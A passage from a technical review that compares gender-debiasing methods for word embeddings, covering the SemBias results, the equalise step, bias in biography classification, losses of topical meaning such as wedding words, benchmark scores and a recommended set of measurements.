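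Protecting one word while neutralising its neighbours can also make the program pair words that are not gender counterparts. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program search for word pairs whose difference resembles *she* minus *he*, and asked crowd workers to judge the 150 best. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after hard debiasing. But the pairs found after debiasing included *bride–wedding*, *witch–witchcraft* and *deer–elk*. The first word in each pair is on the protected list and has kept its gender component, while the second has lost any it had. The difference between them therefore points more along the gender direction than before.

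### SemBias

A test called SemBias, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, measures how well an embedding keeps legitimate gender. Each item contains four word pairs:

- a gendered pair, such as *waiter–waitress*
- a stereotyped pair, such as *doctor–nurse*
- two pairs with no gender relation, such as *dog–cat* and *cup–lid*

For each pair, the program subtracts one word's vector from the other's. It then chooses the pair whose difference has the highest cosine similarity with *he* minus *she*. The correct answer is the gendered pair. Combining each of the 22 gendered pairs with each of the 20 stereotyped ones gives 440 items. Two of the gendered pairs are missing from the word lists used in training, so the 40 items that contain them form a held-out set.

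Yang and Feng and Ding and colleagues give accuracy on the full set and on the held-out items, from which one can work out accuracy on the other 400:

| Embedding | All 440 items | 40 held-out items | Other 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.802 | 0.575 | 0.825 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.825 | 0.325 | 0.875 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | 0.843 | 0.650 | 0.863 |
| Zhao and colleagues' version of GloVe | 0.977 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
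| HSR | 0.859 | 0.100 | 0.935 |
| P-DeSIP | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| U-DeSIP | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.950 |

HSR shows most clearly how the full score can mislead. It changes only the words outside its list, so a listed pair keeps its gender while *doctor* and *nurse* lose some of theirs, and the gendered pair scores highest more often. Right answers on the 400 items with listed pairs rise from 330 to 374. The held-out pairs are just as gendered by definition, but HSR treats them as ordinary words, and right answers on their items fall from 23 to 4. The full score still rises because these items make up only one eleventh of the test.

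Gender is part of what the held-out words mean, so this is a loss of legitimate meaning. A program that uses the embedding to tell which of two such words refers to a woman loses much of the evidence it needs. The same probably happens to other gendered words outside the list.

After hard debiasing, the program's choices on the held-out items seem close to random. In Zhao and colleagues' own run, it chose the gendered pair 25% of the time, the stereotyped pair 27.5% and one of the unrelated pairs 47.5%. Random choice would give 25%, 25% and 50%. This happens because neutralising leaves the differences within all four pairs at right angles to the gender direction. If the program has also equalised *he* and *she*, their difference lies exactly along that direction, so all four pairs score about zero. Kaneko and Bollegala reprint these figures with the last two swapped, which would mean that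 the program chose the stereotyped pair nearly half the time, but the original order fits the geometry better.

The 40 items are a small sample, made by combining only two gendered pairs with the same 20 stereotyped pairs, so damage to one gendered pair can lower the score by as much as 50 percentage points. This is how HSR can score below chance. Anyone who uses SemBias to choose a method should add more gendered pairs that are not in the method's list.

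The two versions of DeSIP score the same on the 400 items, but on the held-out ones P-DeSIP gets 39 right and U-DeSIP gets 20. This is probably because P-DeSIP lets gender reach a word through related words, while U-DeSIP removes that route. The residual that both versions add back cannot explain the gap, because it is at right angles to every "pure gender" difference, including *he* minus *she*, and so contributes nothing to the dot product that the test uses. For any word that DeSIP changes, the gender that remains along *he* minus *she* therefore comes from the fitted vectors.

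A method can score high on SemBias without weakening stereotypes. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compared each SemBias word's similarities to other words before and after debiasing. In Zhao and colleagues' version of GloVe, the gendered words had changed more than the stereotyped ones, mostly by becoming more gendered. *Waiter–waitress* can then score higher than *doctor–nurse* even if *doctor* and *nurse* lean as much as before. Reporting the average lean of the stereotyped words next to the SemBias score therefore helps.

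### The equalise step

Protecting *grandmother* and *grandfather* keeps their gender, but also every other difference between them, such as the closer link between *grandmother* and *babysit*. Neutralising *babysit* only partly corrects this because part of the difference lies outside the gender direction, and equalising the two protected words removes that part.

Take a pair of words with vectors of length one. Let μ be their average, and write a subscript g for the part of a vector along the gender direction. The step first computes what the average contains besides gender,

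ν = μ − μ_g

and then replaces each of the two words w with

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

Both words in a pair have the same ν. The last factor is a unit vector along the gender direction, with opposite signs for the two words, and the square root scales it so that each word's full vector has length one. Every neutralised word is therefore equally close to both words in the pair.

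Subtracting μ_g matters for pairs such as *male* and *female*, which both lie on the female side. Without it, the formula would scale both gender components to the same positive value and make the two words identical.

For an example, let the three entries stand for gender, family and legal exemptions:

- *grandmother* = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- *grandfather* = (−0.48, 0.64, 0.6)

The average is (0.06, 0.72, 0.3), so ν = (0, 0.72, 0.3), with a length of 0.78. The square root is √(1 − 0.78²) ≈ 0.63, and the words become

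- *grandmother* = (0.63, 0.72, 0.3)
- *grandfather* = (−0.63, 0.72, 0.3)

Equalising has moved half of *grandfather*'s legal meaning to *grandmother*. If *regulation* is (0, 0, 1), its dot product with *grandfather* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and with *grandmother* it rises from 0 to 0.3. The equalised vectors therefore give a language model little basis for assigning a higher probability to *to grandfather a regulation* than to *to grandmother a regulation*, which is the drawback that Bolukbasi and colleagues named. If the third entry stood for babysitting and belonged to *grandmother*, the same calculation would remove a stereotype. The formula treats both cases the same way, so a person has to decide which pairs to equalise.

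The step also makes the two words more gendered. For vectors of length one, the formula implies that

1 − ‖ν‖² = ‖d/2‖² + ‖μ_g‖²

where d is the pair difference before equalising. The two words therefore end up at least as far apart as they were, and the whole distance between them now lies along the gender direction. If the original difference had a cosine of 0.74 with that direction, as in the calculation with ten pairs, the gender gap between the words would grow by about 35%.

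Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a gentler alternative, soft debiasing, which multiplies all word vectors by one matrix T. It chooses T to make the following sum small:

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W contains all the words, N the neutral words and B the gender direction. The first term keeps the dot products between words close to their original values, and the second reduces the gender component of the neutral words. With λ = 0.2, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing. A very large λ would also remove the gender component from gendered words. The neutral words span all 300 dimensions, so the second term can reach zero only if T removes the gender direction altogether, and T applies to *she* as much as to *nurse*.

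### Neutralising every word

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, deliberately removed gender from every word, including *he*, *she* and *mrs*. They also equalised gendered pairs, which gave both words in each pair the same vector.

They trained a program to predict a person's occupation from a short online biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. They used GloVe embeddings with 100 numbers per word and took the gender direction from the ten pairs of 2016. For comparison, they deleted pronouns and other gendered words from the text. To measure bias, they calculated the difference between the shares of women's and men's biographies that the program classified correctly in each occupation, then averaged these differences. They trained a second program to predict the person's gender from the first program's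 internal representation of the biography.

| Version | Correct occupation | Average gap between women and men | Correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Every word neutralised | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap. Neutralising every word reduced it by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Deleting the gendered words reduced it just as much but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because it leaves the sentences incomplete.

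Prost and colleagues explain the result for hard debiasing in terms of signal and noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are not gendered, but in the original embedding they lean in various directions. The average lean of a whole biography is therefore a poor guide to the person's gender, although the gendered words alone separate women's biographies from men's quite clearly. Hard debiasing sets the lean of the other 95% to zero, so the program can pick up the person's gender clearly from the gendered words. It can then learn from its training data that nurses are mostly women and surgeons mostly men. Equalising may strengthen the signal further by making protected pairs more gendered.

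Occupation explains most of the 66% accuracy in guessing gender, which seems high for an embedding without gender. By the paper's counts of biographies, always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time, and guessing the more common gender within each occupation would be right about 63% of the time. Any representation that predicts occupation well will allow the second kind of guess.

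Neutralising every word without equalising left a gap of 10.3 points, worse than the original embedding, while equalising alone left a gap of 8.0. Removing one direction leaves much of the difference between *he* and *she* in place, so the program can still distinguish them. Removing more directions might prevent this, but words would also lose more of their original neighbours, as Kresin and colleagues found.

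Hard debiasing reduced bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, as it had for Wang and colleagues. Yang and Feng report that the gap in scores between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them was 30.2 points with the original GloVe, 15.7 with hard debiasing and 2.0 with HSR. Scores on ordinary text hardly changed, at 66.5 for the original and 66.2 for both methods.

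The stereotype has a different source in each task. In the pronoun task, it comes largely from the gender associations of words such as *nurse*, and the program needs the gender of *she* to connect that pronoun with *the waitress*. In the biographies, the pronoun reveals the person's gender, and the program learns the stereotype from the link between gender and occupation in its training data.

### Learning what to preserve from examples

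Kaneko and Bollegala replaced the fixed rule with an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder E that turns each vector into a new one and a decoder D that tries to recover the original from it. The encoder's output is the debiased embedding. They trained it with four groups of words:

- 223 female words and 223 male words, from Zhao and colleagues' lists
- 1,031 neutral words, which two annotators chose from the 3,000 most frequent English words
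- 166 occupations with a gender stereotype, from the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

- L_f preserves female gender. A small network C_f rates how female an encoded word is, and the loss is (C_f(E(w)) − 1)² for a listed female word and C_f(E(w))² for any other word.
- L_m does the same for male words.
- L_g is the sum of (v·E(w))² over the neutral and stereotyped words, where v is the average difference between the encoded male and female words. It pushes these words towards a right angle with the gender direction. (The printed formula has w in place of E(w), but the accompanying text describes the debiased vector.)
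- L_r is the sum of ‖D(E(w)) − w‖² over all words, and keeps the rest of the meaning.

The losses treat neutral and stereotyped words alike, so the method in effect has three groups of words. Its main advantage over a protected list is that the encoder applies to every word, so it can preserve gender in an unlisted word whose vector resembles those of listed words.

In practice the method changes little. Kaneko and Bollegala gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 1 and each of the other losses a weight of 0.0001. On the held-out SemBias items, they report an accuracy of 65%, compared with 57.5% for the original GloVe. But an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input, with no gender terms, reached 62.5%, one item fewer than the full method. On the full test, this autoencoder reduced stereotyped answers from 10.9% to 8.2%, and adding the gender terms reduced them only to 8.0%.

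The method preserves gendered words well largely because it changes very little. Yang and Feng found that the average gender lean of the 1,000 most stereotyped words fell only from 0.0375 to 0.0366, and that a clustering program could still sort all of them by gender. Kolling and colleagues found almost all the SemBias words nearly unchanged. The small changes did have some effect, since the gap in the pronoun task narrowed from 30.2 to 18.8 points.

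### Which choice suits which use

Neutralising every word and equalising the pairs is the better starting point for a program that makes decisions about people, such as one that sorts job applications. The program does not need an applicant's gender, and protected words would reveal it. The evidence comes from one dataset and one type of classifier, so users should measure the gap between women and men again on their own data.

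Pronoun resolution, translation and search need gendered words to keep their gender, and Zhao and colleagues point out that some uses in medicine and social science do too. For these uses, the user should protect gendered words and compile the list of them carefully. One way to extend the list is to sort all unprotected words by their dot product with the gender direction and read the few hundred at each end before neutralising anything. Gendered words the list has missed should be concentrated there, along with the stereotyped words the user wants to correct. A dictionary can settle many of the doubtful cases.

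Equalising is a separate decision. It suits pairs whose remaining differences are mostly stereotypes or chance patterns in the text, and applications in which neither word of a pair should be closer than the other to a neutral word. For text prediction or legal search, *grandfather* and *grandmother* should be left off the list of pairs to equalise, as should *wizard* and *witch* if the text includes software manuals. The user can still protect these words from neutralising, but *babysit* will remain closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*.

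## Measuring how much meaning was lost

In one test of HSR, words close to *wedding* lost more than half of their connection with it, yet HSR improved the embedding's scores on standard word-similarity benchmarks. These results can both be right, because a score averaged over many kinds of words can rise even if a small group of them loses meaning.

### Words near wedding, service, family and religion

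Ding and colleagues chose four words and, for each one, took the 200 words with the highest cosine similarity to it. They debiased these neighbours in two ways, by regression on Yang and Feng's gendered words and by regression on pair differences. Then they averaged the absolute dot product between the chosen word and its 200 neighbours:

| Word | Original | HSR | Pair differences |
|---|---|---|---|
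| *wedding* | 11.22 | 4.34 (39%) | 7.01 (62%) |
| *service* | 9.96 | 5.61 (56%) | 6.67 (67%) |
| *family* | 13.51 | 8.90 (66%) | 10.69 (79%) |
| *religion* | 20.27 | 9.85 (49%) | 13.59 (67%) |

Chance does not explain the gap, because the standard errors are 0.30 or less and pair differences scored higher for at least 99% of each word's neighbours. The test comes closer than the paper's other experiments to isolating the effect of subtracting paired words, because it leaves out DeSIP's causal steps.

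But a dot product can fall without any loss of meaning. If a method halved every entry of *cake*, its dot product with *wedding* would halve too, while the cosine would stay the same. HSR does shrink vectors. If the neighbours have an average cosine of 0.45 with *wedding*, a dot product of 11.22 implies vectors with a length of about five. At that length, HSR with α = 60 removes 38% of the content along an average direction. The average loss for HSR in the table is 48%, so shrinkage could account for much of it.

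Comparing topics within one method avoids this problem, because uniform shrinkage would lower all four scores by the same percentage. With HSR, *wedding* kept 39% and *service* kept 56%, so wedding words lost a further 31% relative to service words. With pair differences, the further loss was only 7%. For *religion*, it was 14% with HSR and zero with pair differences. These relative losses are the best evidence in the experiment that whole-word removal harms particular topics. *Service* is an imperfect baseline, since the list of gendered words includes *maidservant*. *Family* also kept more than *service* with both methods, which is odd for HSR given the kinship terms on its list.

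HSR also had far more predictors, with up to 446 gendered words compared with 11 or 20 pairs in the "pure gender" list. Regression on 20 pair differences can change a vector along at most 20 of the 300 dimensions, whereas HSR shrinks all 300. A method that removes less of everything will keep more of the wedding meaning, and the test does not measure how much gender each method removed. A fairer comparison would adjust α until both methods removed the same amount of gender.

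Ding and colleagues picked the 200 words because they were close to *wedding*, so almost any disturbance of the vectors would lower the average. The neighbours probably include *bride* and *bridegroom*, which the published version of HSR leaves unchanged. If the test did not exclude them, the regression used *bride* to predict *bride* and removed much of its vector. Some of the loss may be desirable. If *wedding* and one of its neighbours both lean female, removing gender should lower their dot product slightly.

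### Did the test measure what was left or what was removed?

According to the appendix, "the fitted word vectors are used as reduced-bias word vectors", and the manuscript version by Ding and colleagues has the same wording. In statistics, fitted values are the predictions of a regression. But HSR subtracts the prediction and keeps the remainder, in both Yang and Feng's algorithm and the software described in WEFE's *HalfSiblingRegression*. If the table shows predictions, a high score means the method would remove a lot, and the ranking reverses. The prediction and remainder add up to the original vector, so in that case the debiased neighbours of *wedding* would keep at least 61% with HSR and at least 38% with pair differences.

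The size of the scores helps to narrow this down. For regression on random directions, the prediction accounts on average for a share of the dot product equal to the number of directions divided by 300:

| Pairs used | Expected in the prediction | Expected in the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4% | 96% |
| 20 | 7% | 93% |
| 222 | 74% | 26% |

The reported shares for pair differences are 62% to 79%. If Ding and colleagues used their short list, these can hardly be predictions. They are lower than expected even for remainders, perhaps because *his* and *hers* differ extremely in frequency, which could tilt the difference between their vectors towards something that many words share. If they used the long list from Zhao and colleagues, from which they also computed pair differences, the shares are about what predictions would give.

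The HSR column suggests that the scores measure the remainder. If they measured prediction, the gendered words would have predicted the neighbours of *wedding* less well than those of *service*, even though the list contains *bride*, *brides*, *bridegroom* and *dowry*. The high score for *family* is evidence against the remainder reading, because kinship terms should predict family words well. On balance, it seems more likely that the table shows what was left, as intended. The paper links to a code repository, and rerunning the test with both lists would settle the question.

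### Scores on word-similarity benchmarks

To score an embedding on a word-similarity benchmark, a program computes the cosine for every pair and compares the resulting order with the order of the human ratings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Yang and Feng and Ding and colleagues used the same eight benchmarks and the same Wikipedia embedding:

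| Benchmark | Original GloVe | Hard debiasing | Kaneko and Bollegala | Zhao and colleagues | HSR | P-DeSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 0.7540 | 0.7648 | 0.7546 | 0.7457 | 0.7764 | 0.7794 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.6199 | 0.6207 | 0.6003 | 0.6286 | 0.6554 | 0.6856 |
| Rare Words | 0.3722 | 0.3720 | 0.3450 | 0.3989 | 0.3868 | 0.3970 |
| MEN | 0.7216 | 0.7212 | 0.6974 | 0.7446 | 0.7353 | 0.7484 |
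| MTurk-287 | 0.6480 | 0.6468 | 0.6418 | 0.6617 | 0.6335 | 0.6452 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.6486 | 0.6504 | 0.6391 | 0.6619 | 0.6652 | 0.6741 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.3474 | 0.3501 | 0.3389 | 0.3700 | 0.3971 | 0.3765 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.2038 | 0.2034 | 0.1877 | 0.2219 | 0.2635 | 0.2286 |

HSR and P-DeSIP both score higher than the original embeddings on every benchmark except MTurk-287. P-DeSIP scores higher than HSR on six of the eight benchmarks but clearly lower on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. The average scores are 0.539 for the original embeddings, 0.564 for HSR and 0.567 for P-DeSIP. U-DeSIP stays within 0.006 of P-DeSIP on every benchmark. Some of the gaps are too small to interpret, especially on RG65, which has only 65 word pairs.

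Kaneko and Bollegala's method lowers seven of the eight scores but barely affects how strongly stereotyped words lean toward one gender. Benchmark scores can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with gender.

The two benchmarks on which HSR does best, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, measure how similar two words are, not whether they belong to the same topic. "Wedding" and "cake", for example, should get a low rating because they are related but not similar. An embedding that places topically related words close together scores badly on these benchmarks, so a method that weakens topical connections can score better. P-DeSIP is ahead on WordSim-353 and the MTurk sets, which give more credit for relatedness. This is what one would expect if HSR removes more topical meaning than DeSIP does, although other differences between the methods could produce the same pattern.

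Yang and Feng also tested sentences, representing each one by the average of its word vectors. They compared the similarities with human ratings on 20 sets of sentence pairs. HSR raised the correlation on 16 of them. The largest gain was on a set of forum posts about beliefs, from 35.85 to 55.79 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The largest loss was on a set of paraphrases, from 42.05 to 38.62. Hard debiasing slightly lowered most of the scores.

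### Why scores can rise when wedding words lose meaning

HSR probably improves the benchmarks by removing something that nearly all words share. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that word vectors are not centered on zero. In a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, the vectors had an average length of 8.30, and the average of all the vectors had a length of 3.15. Two random words therefore have an average dot product of 3.15², or about 9.9, even if they are unrelated. After subtracting this common vector, they found that a few main directions still accounted for much of the length of most word vectors, and that the first two largely reflected word frequency.

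*Honeymoon*, *carburettor*, *bride* and *uncle* all contain the common vector. If 446 gendered words share it as much as other words do, then s² along its direction is at least 446 × 9.9, or about 4,400. With α = 60, HSR leaves 60/(4,400 + 60), or about 1%, of the common vector, and it would remove just as much using a list of 446 words about sailing.

An embedding can lose meaning and still score higher on a benchmark, as a small example shows. Each word's vector has three entries, which stand for frequency, weddings and farming. Two common but unrelated words have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.9. Two rarer, related words have the vectors (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8, so the embedding wrongly ranks the unrelated pair as more similar. Removing the frequency entry and halving every wedding entry changes the cosines to 0 for the unrelated pair and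 0.86 for the related pair. The order is now correct, and the benchmark score rises from the worst possible to perfect, although every word has lost half of any wedding meaning it had.

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives the same explanation for why removing the main directions helps. If these directions represent frequency, they add to the cosine between two words without reflecting what the words mean.

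Two experiments without any list of gendered words serve as controls. In *Causally Denoise Word Embeddings Using Half-Sibling Regression*, Yang and Liu ran the same kind of regression with 179 function words, such as *the*, *of* and *to*, and set α to 50. Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average vector and removed the first two main directions from GloVe. The table shows the scores before and after each treatment:

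| What the method removes | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gendered words predict (HSR) | 0.347 → 0.397 | 0.204 → 0.264 | 0.620 → 0.655 |
| What function words predict | 0.408 → 0.473 | 0.284 → 0.398 | 0.738 → 0.789 |
| Average vector and two main directions | 0.408 → 0.450 | 0.283 → 0.322 | 0.738 → 0.768 |

Function words improve all three scores by more than gendered words do. The same is true of most of the sentence tests, where higher numbers again mean closer agreement with people:

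| Sentence tests | Gendered words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 48.92 → 51.27 | 53.39 → 58.15 |
| 2013 | 46.90 → 52.46 | 52.26 → 63.31 |
| 2014 | 50.99 → 60.07 | 56.29 → 69.23 |
| 2015 | 51.26 → 61.36 | 55.68 → 72.19 |
| SICK | 62.11 → 62.56 | 66.64 → 71.62 |

The controls are inexact because they started from a different GloVe embedding with higher scores, and because Yang and Liu also corrected the function words, which helped somewhat. Still, the results suggest that HSR would have improved the benchmarks even if its list had contained no gendered words. A stricter control would be to run HSR on the same embedding with 446 randomly chosen words of similar frequency.

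Wedding words also make up too little of a benchmark to affect its score much. Suppose ten of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999 were about weddings, and a method destroyed their meaning so completely that their ranking became random. The rank correlation would fall by about 1%, from 0.347 to 0.344. HSR's gain on this benchmark is around 14 times as large as that drop. Its gain is larger still on SimVerb-3500, which contains only verbs and so doesn't test nouns like *honeymoon* or *bridesmaid*.

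Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, unintentionally provide a striking demonstration. One of their methods starts with two sets of words, subtracts every word in one set from every word in the other, and removes the main direction of these differences. In their test of gender bias the two sets are science words and art words, and in another test they are flowers and insects. Lauscher and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for GloVe, with the benchmark scores multiplied by 100:

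| Embedding | Correct classification | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and art, original | 100% | 36.9 | 60.5 |
| Science and art, direction removed | 50.6% | 36.9 | 59.6 |
| Flowers and insects, original | 100% | 36.9 | 60.5 |
| Flowers and insects, direction removed | 54.5% | 36.8 | 60.7 |

After the change, the classifier could barely distinguish flowers from insects, yet benchmark scores hardly changed. Lauscher and colleagues conclude from the benchmarks that the method "fully retains the useful semantic information", but they also note that nobody would want flowers and insects to become indistinguishable. When they applied their neural-network method to a fastText embedding, science and art words remained almost perfectly separable, but the SimLex-999 score fell from 38.2 to 34.1 and the WordSim-353 score from 73.8 to 65.1. Drops of that size are good evidence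 of widespread damage, but a steady score is only weak evidence that a particular topic is unharmed.

This also applies to later work. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports that SimLex-999 scores fall only slightly with its own method and others, and it lists the nearest neighbours of a random sample of words before and after debiasing. The neighbours are more informative than the score, but a random sample is unlikely to contain many wedding words.

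### Tagging and entity recognition

Ding and colleagues also tested whether debiased vectors still work in other programs, using three tasks: labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on (tagging), dividing sentences into phrases (chunking), and finding the names of people, places and organisations (entity recognition). They scored each task by F1, where 1 is perfect.

They ran each task in two ways. In the replacement design, they trained a program on the original vectors and then swapped in the debiased ones for the test. In the retraining design, they trained a new program on the debiased vectors. The figures are changes in F1 compared with the original embedding:

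| Embedding | Tagging, replaced | Chunking, replaced | Entities, replaced | Tagging, retrained | Chunking, retrained | Entities, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | −0.0776 | −0.0653 | −0.0118 | −0.0194 | −0.0106 | −0.0050 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | −0.1021 | −0.0702 | −0.0353 | −0.0071 | −0.0069 | −0.0013 |
| Zhao and colleagues | −0.0987 | −0.0702 | −0.0294 | −0.0027 | 0.0000 | −0.0011 |
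| HSR | −0.0666 | −0.0377 | −0.0055 | −0.0055 | 0.0002 | −0.0017 |
| P-DeSIP | −0.0133 | −0.0108 | −0.0014 | −0.0018 | −0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| U-DeSIP | −0.0107 | −0.0110 | −0.0007 | −0.0010 | 0.0032 | 0.0005 |

Both versions of DeSIP do far better than the others under replacement, but this design mainly measures how closely the new vectors match the ones the program was trained on. If someone rotated the whole embedding, every cosine would stay the same and no meaning would be lost, yet a program trained on the old vectors would fail. Kaneko and Bollegala's method preserves the relations between words almost completely but has the largest losses under replacement, probably because its encoder represents the same information in different coordinates. Hard debiasing rescales vectors to length one, which could make a program trained on longer vectors less accurate.

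Replacement is the right test for someone who wants to put a debiased embedding into a finished program without retraining the program. Retraining is a better way to measure lost meaning, and with it the differences nearly disappear. DeSIP still has a slight lead over HSR in tagging, by 0.0037 for P-DeSIP, but the paper gives only one figure per condition and doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

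None of the three tasks depends much on weddings or religion. A tagger has to label *honeymoon* as a noun, which it can learn to do from an embedding that has lost most of the word's connection with *bride*. A relevant test would depend on topic, such as sorting news articles into weddings, crime, religion and other subjects.

Yang and Liu's results also show that word vectors can improve on a benchmark but perform about the same in practice. Their regression on function words raised the GloVe sentence-similarity scores by an average of 22%. But when they used the same vectors to classify reviews as positive or negative, accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points on each of four datasets.

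### Gender that programs can still recover

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender information remains after debiasing, which makes the loss of meaning harder to justify. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original news embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a clustering program to divide them into two groups. After hard debiasing, the groups still matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. For Zhao and colleagues' version of GloVe, the figure was 85.6%.

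They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words that leaned strongly male or female and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original lean correctly for 88.9% of the words after hard debiasing and 96.5% in Zhao and colleagues' embedding, compared with over 98% in the embeddings without debiasing. Across the vocabulary of the news embedding, the correlation between a word's original lean and the share of male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.741 to 0.686.

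Later papers repeated these tests on the Wikipedia embedding. Yang and Feng and Ding and colleagues report:

| Embedding | Clustering | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.5% | 90.7% |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 100% | 99.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 85.6% | 98.2% |
| HSR | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| P-DeSIP | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| U-DeSIP | 79.2% | 85.5% |

Yang and Feng designed HSR to break up these groups, but the groups are easier to find after HSR than after hard debiasing. An embedding can therefore lose most of the connection between *wedding* and its neighbours while a program can still correctly sort 94% of stereotyped words by gender. DeSIP does better on both tests, but the program still sorts 79% of the words correctly, far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Wang and colleagues got only 62.1% for hard debiasing, so clustering scores from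 different papers are not directly comparable.

The formula for HSR shows why so much remains. It multiplies every ordinary word by one matrix, and for any positive α this step can be reversed:

y = y′ + VVᵀy′ / α

Here y′ is the debiased vector, y is the original and V contains the gendered words. In the earlier example, *cake* became (0.15, 0.2, 2) after HSR with α = 2. Its dot products with *bride* and *bridegroom* are 0.55 and 0.25. Half the sum of 0.55 times *bride* and 0.25 times *bridegroom* is (0.15, 0.8, 0). Adding this to the debiased vector restores *cake* to (0.3, 1, 2).

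HSR leaves the gendered words unchanged, so anyone who has the debiased embedding, the word list and α can recover the original. A program trained on the debiased vectors can learn to undo part of the change by giving more weight to the directions that HSR has shrunk. This can restore wedding meaning as much as gender, which may be why HSR's losses nearly disappear after retraining. Programs that use cosines directly, such as a search for similar words, cannot make this correction.

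Projection removal, by contrast, sets a word's component along the chosen direction to exactly zero, so the original value can't be read from the new vector. It leaves all the other directions that correlate with gender, and Gonen and Goldberg's programs relied on those.

However, a debiasing method should not aim for a clustering score of 50%. The male-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's test include *rookie*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*, and the female-leaning ones include *bra*, *diets* and *sew*. A program that separates sport from clothing would group many of these words correctly without any information about gender. To reach 50%, a method might have to make sport and clothing indistinguishable, much as Lauscher and colleagues did with flowers and insects.

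Restricting the test to occupations reduces this problem. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) clustered the 50 most stereotyped male and female professions and reports accuracies of 59.7% and 57.4% for its two methods, averaged over 15 runs. Most of the earlier methods it tested did no better than the original embeddings. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) repeats the criticism in its review of work on static embeddings.

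### A recommended set of measurements

The main measurement should be a topic score that uses cosines, so that shrinkage alone cannot change it. Choose a topic word t, such as *wedding*, a set R of ordinary words related to it and a set U of random words, and compute

T = average cos(t, r) − average cos(t, u)

where r runs over R and u over U. Subtracting the average for random words takes out whatever all words share. Dividing T after debiasing by T before gives the share of the topic that remains. The related words should come from a thesaurus or a different embedding, since picking the nearest neighbours in the embedding under test exaggerates the loss. All gendered words on the method's list should be left out of R.

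The score needs the following comparisons and additions:

1. **Control topics.** Compute the same share for topics with little connection to the word list, such as weather or chemistry. If weddings keep 60% and weather keeps 95%, the damage is selective. If both keep 60%, the method is damaging the embedding as a whole.
2. **Random lists.** Run the method again with the same number of random words or pairs, matched for frequency, and repeat this about 20 times. A loss within the range of the random runs probably comes from the number of words removed, not from what they mean.
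3. **Equal removal of gender.** When comparing two methods, adjust their settings until the average lean of a held-out set of stereotyped words is the same. Measure the lean as a cosine with a pair difference that neither method used.
4. **Neighbours.** Kresin and colleagues define neighbour stability as the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that are the same before and after. If *honeymoon* keeps six of its ten nearest neighbours, its stability is 0.6. Report the average for each topic, and read the lists to see whether the words that dropped out were stereotyped or useful.
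5. **Recoverable gender.** Cluster stereotyped occupations, and train a classifier on some of them to predict the lean of the rest. Repeat both with different random starting points, and use the original embedding and a random guess as the two ends of the scale. SemBias, with extra pairs from outside the method's list, checks the opposite error of removing gender that belongs to a word.
6. **Benchmarks.** Run one benchmark for similarity, such as SimLex-999, and one for relatedness, such as WordSim-353. Treat a large drop as a warning, and compare any gain with the gain from regression on function words.
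7. **The intended use.** Test the embedding in the program that will use it, with several training runs. If that program will not be trained again, use replacement. Otherwise retrain it, and include examples from the topics most at risk.

A user with little time should start with the topic score, the control topics and the neighbour lists. They require only the two embeddings and a few dozen words per topic, and they can show damage to wedding words that would be missed in an average over thousands of other pairs.

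## Methods that specify which meaning to keep

Some methods first specify what a word should still mean after debiasing, using dictionary definitions, a reserved part of the vector or a second set of labels. DeSIP, from Ding and colleagues, instead relies on subtraction and a residual to keep other meaning. Most methods that specify the meaning to keep still need some gendered words or gender labels, which can bring in meaning other than gender, such as weddings.

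### Dictionary definitions as a guide

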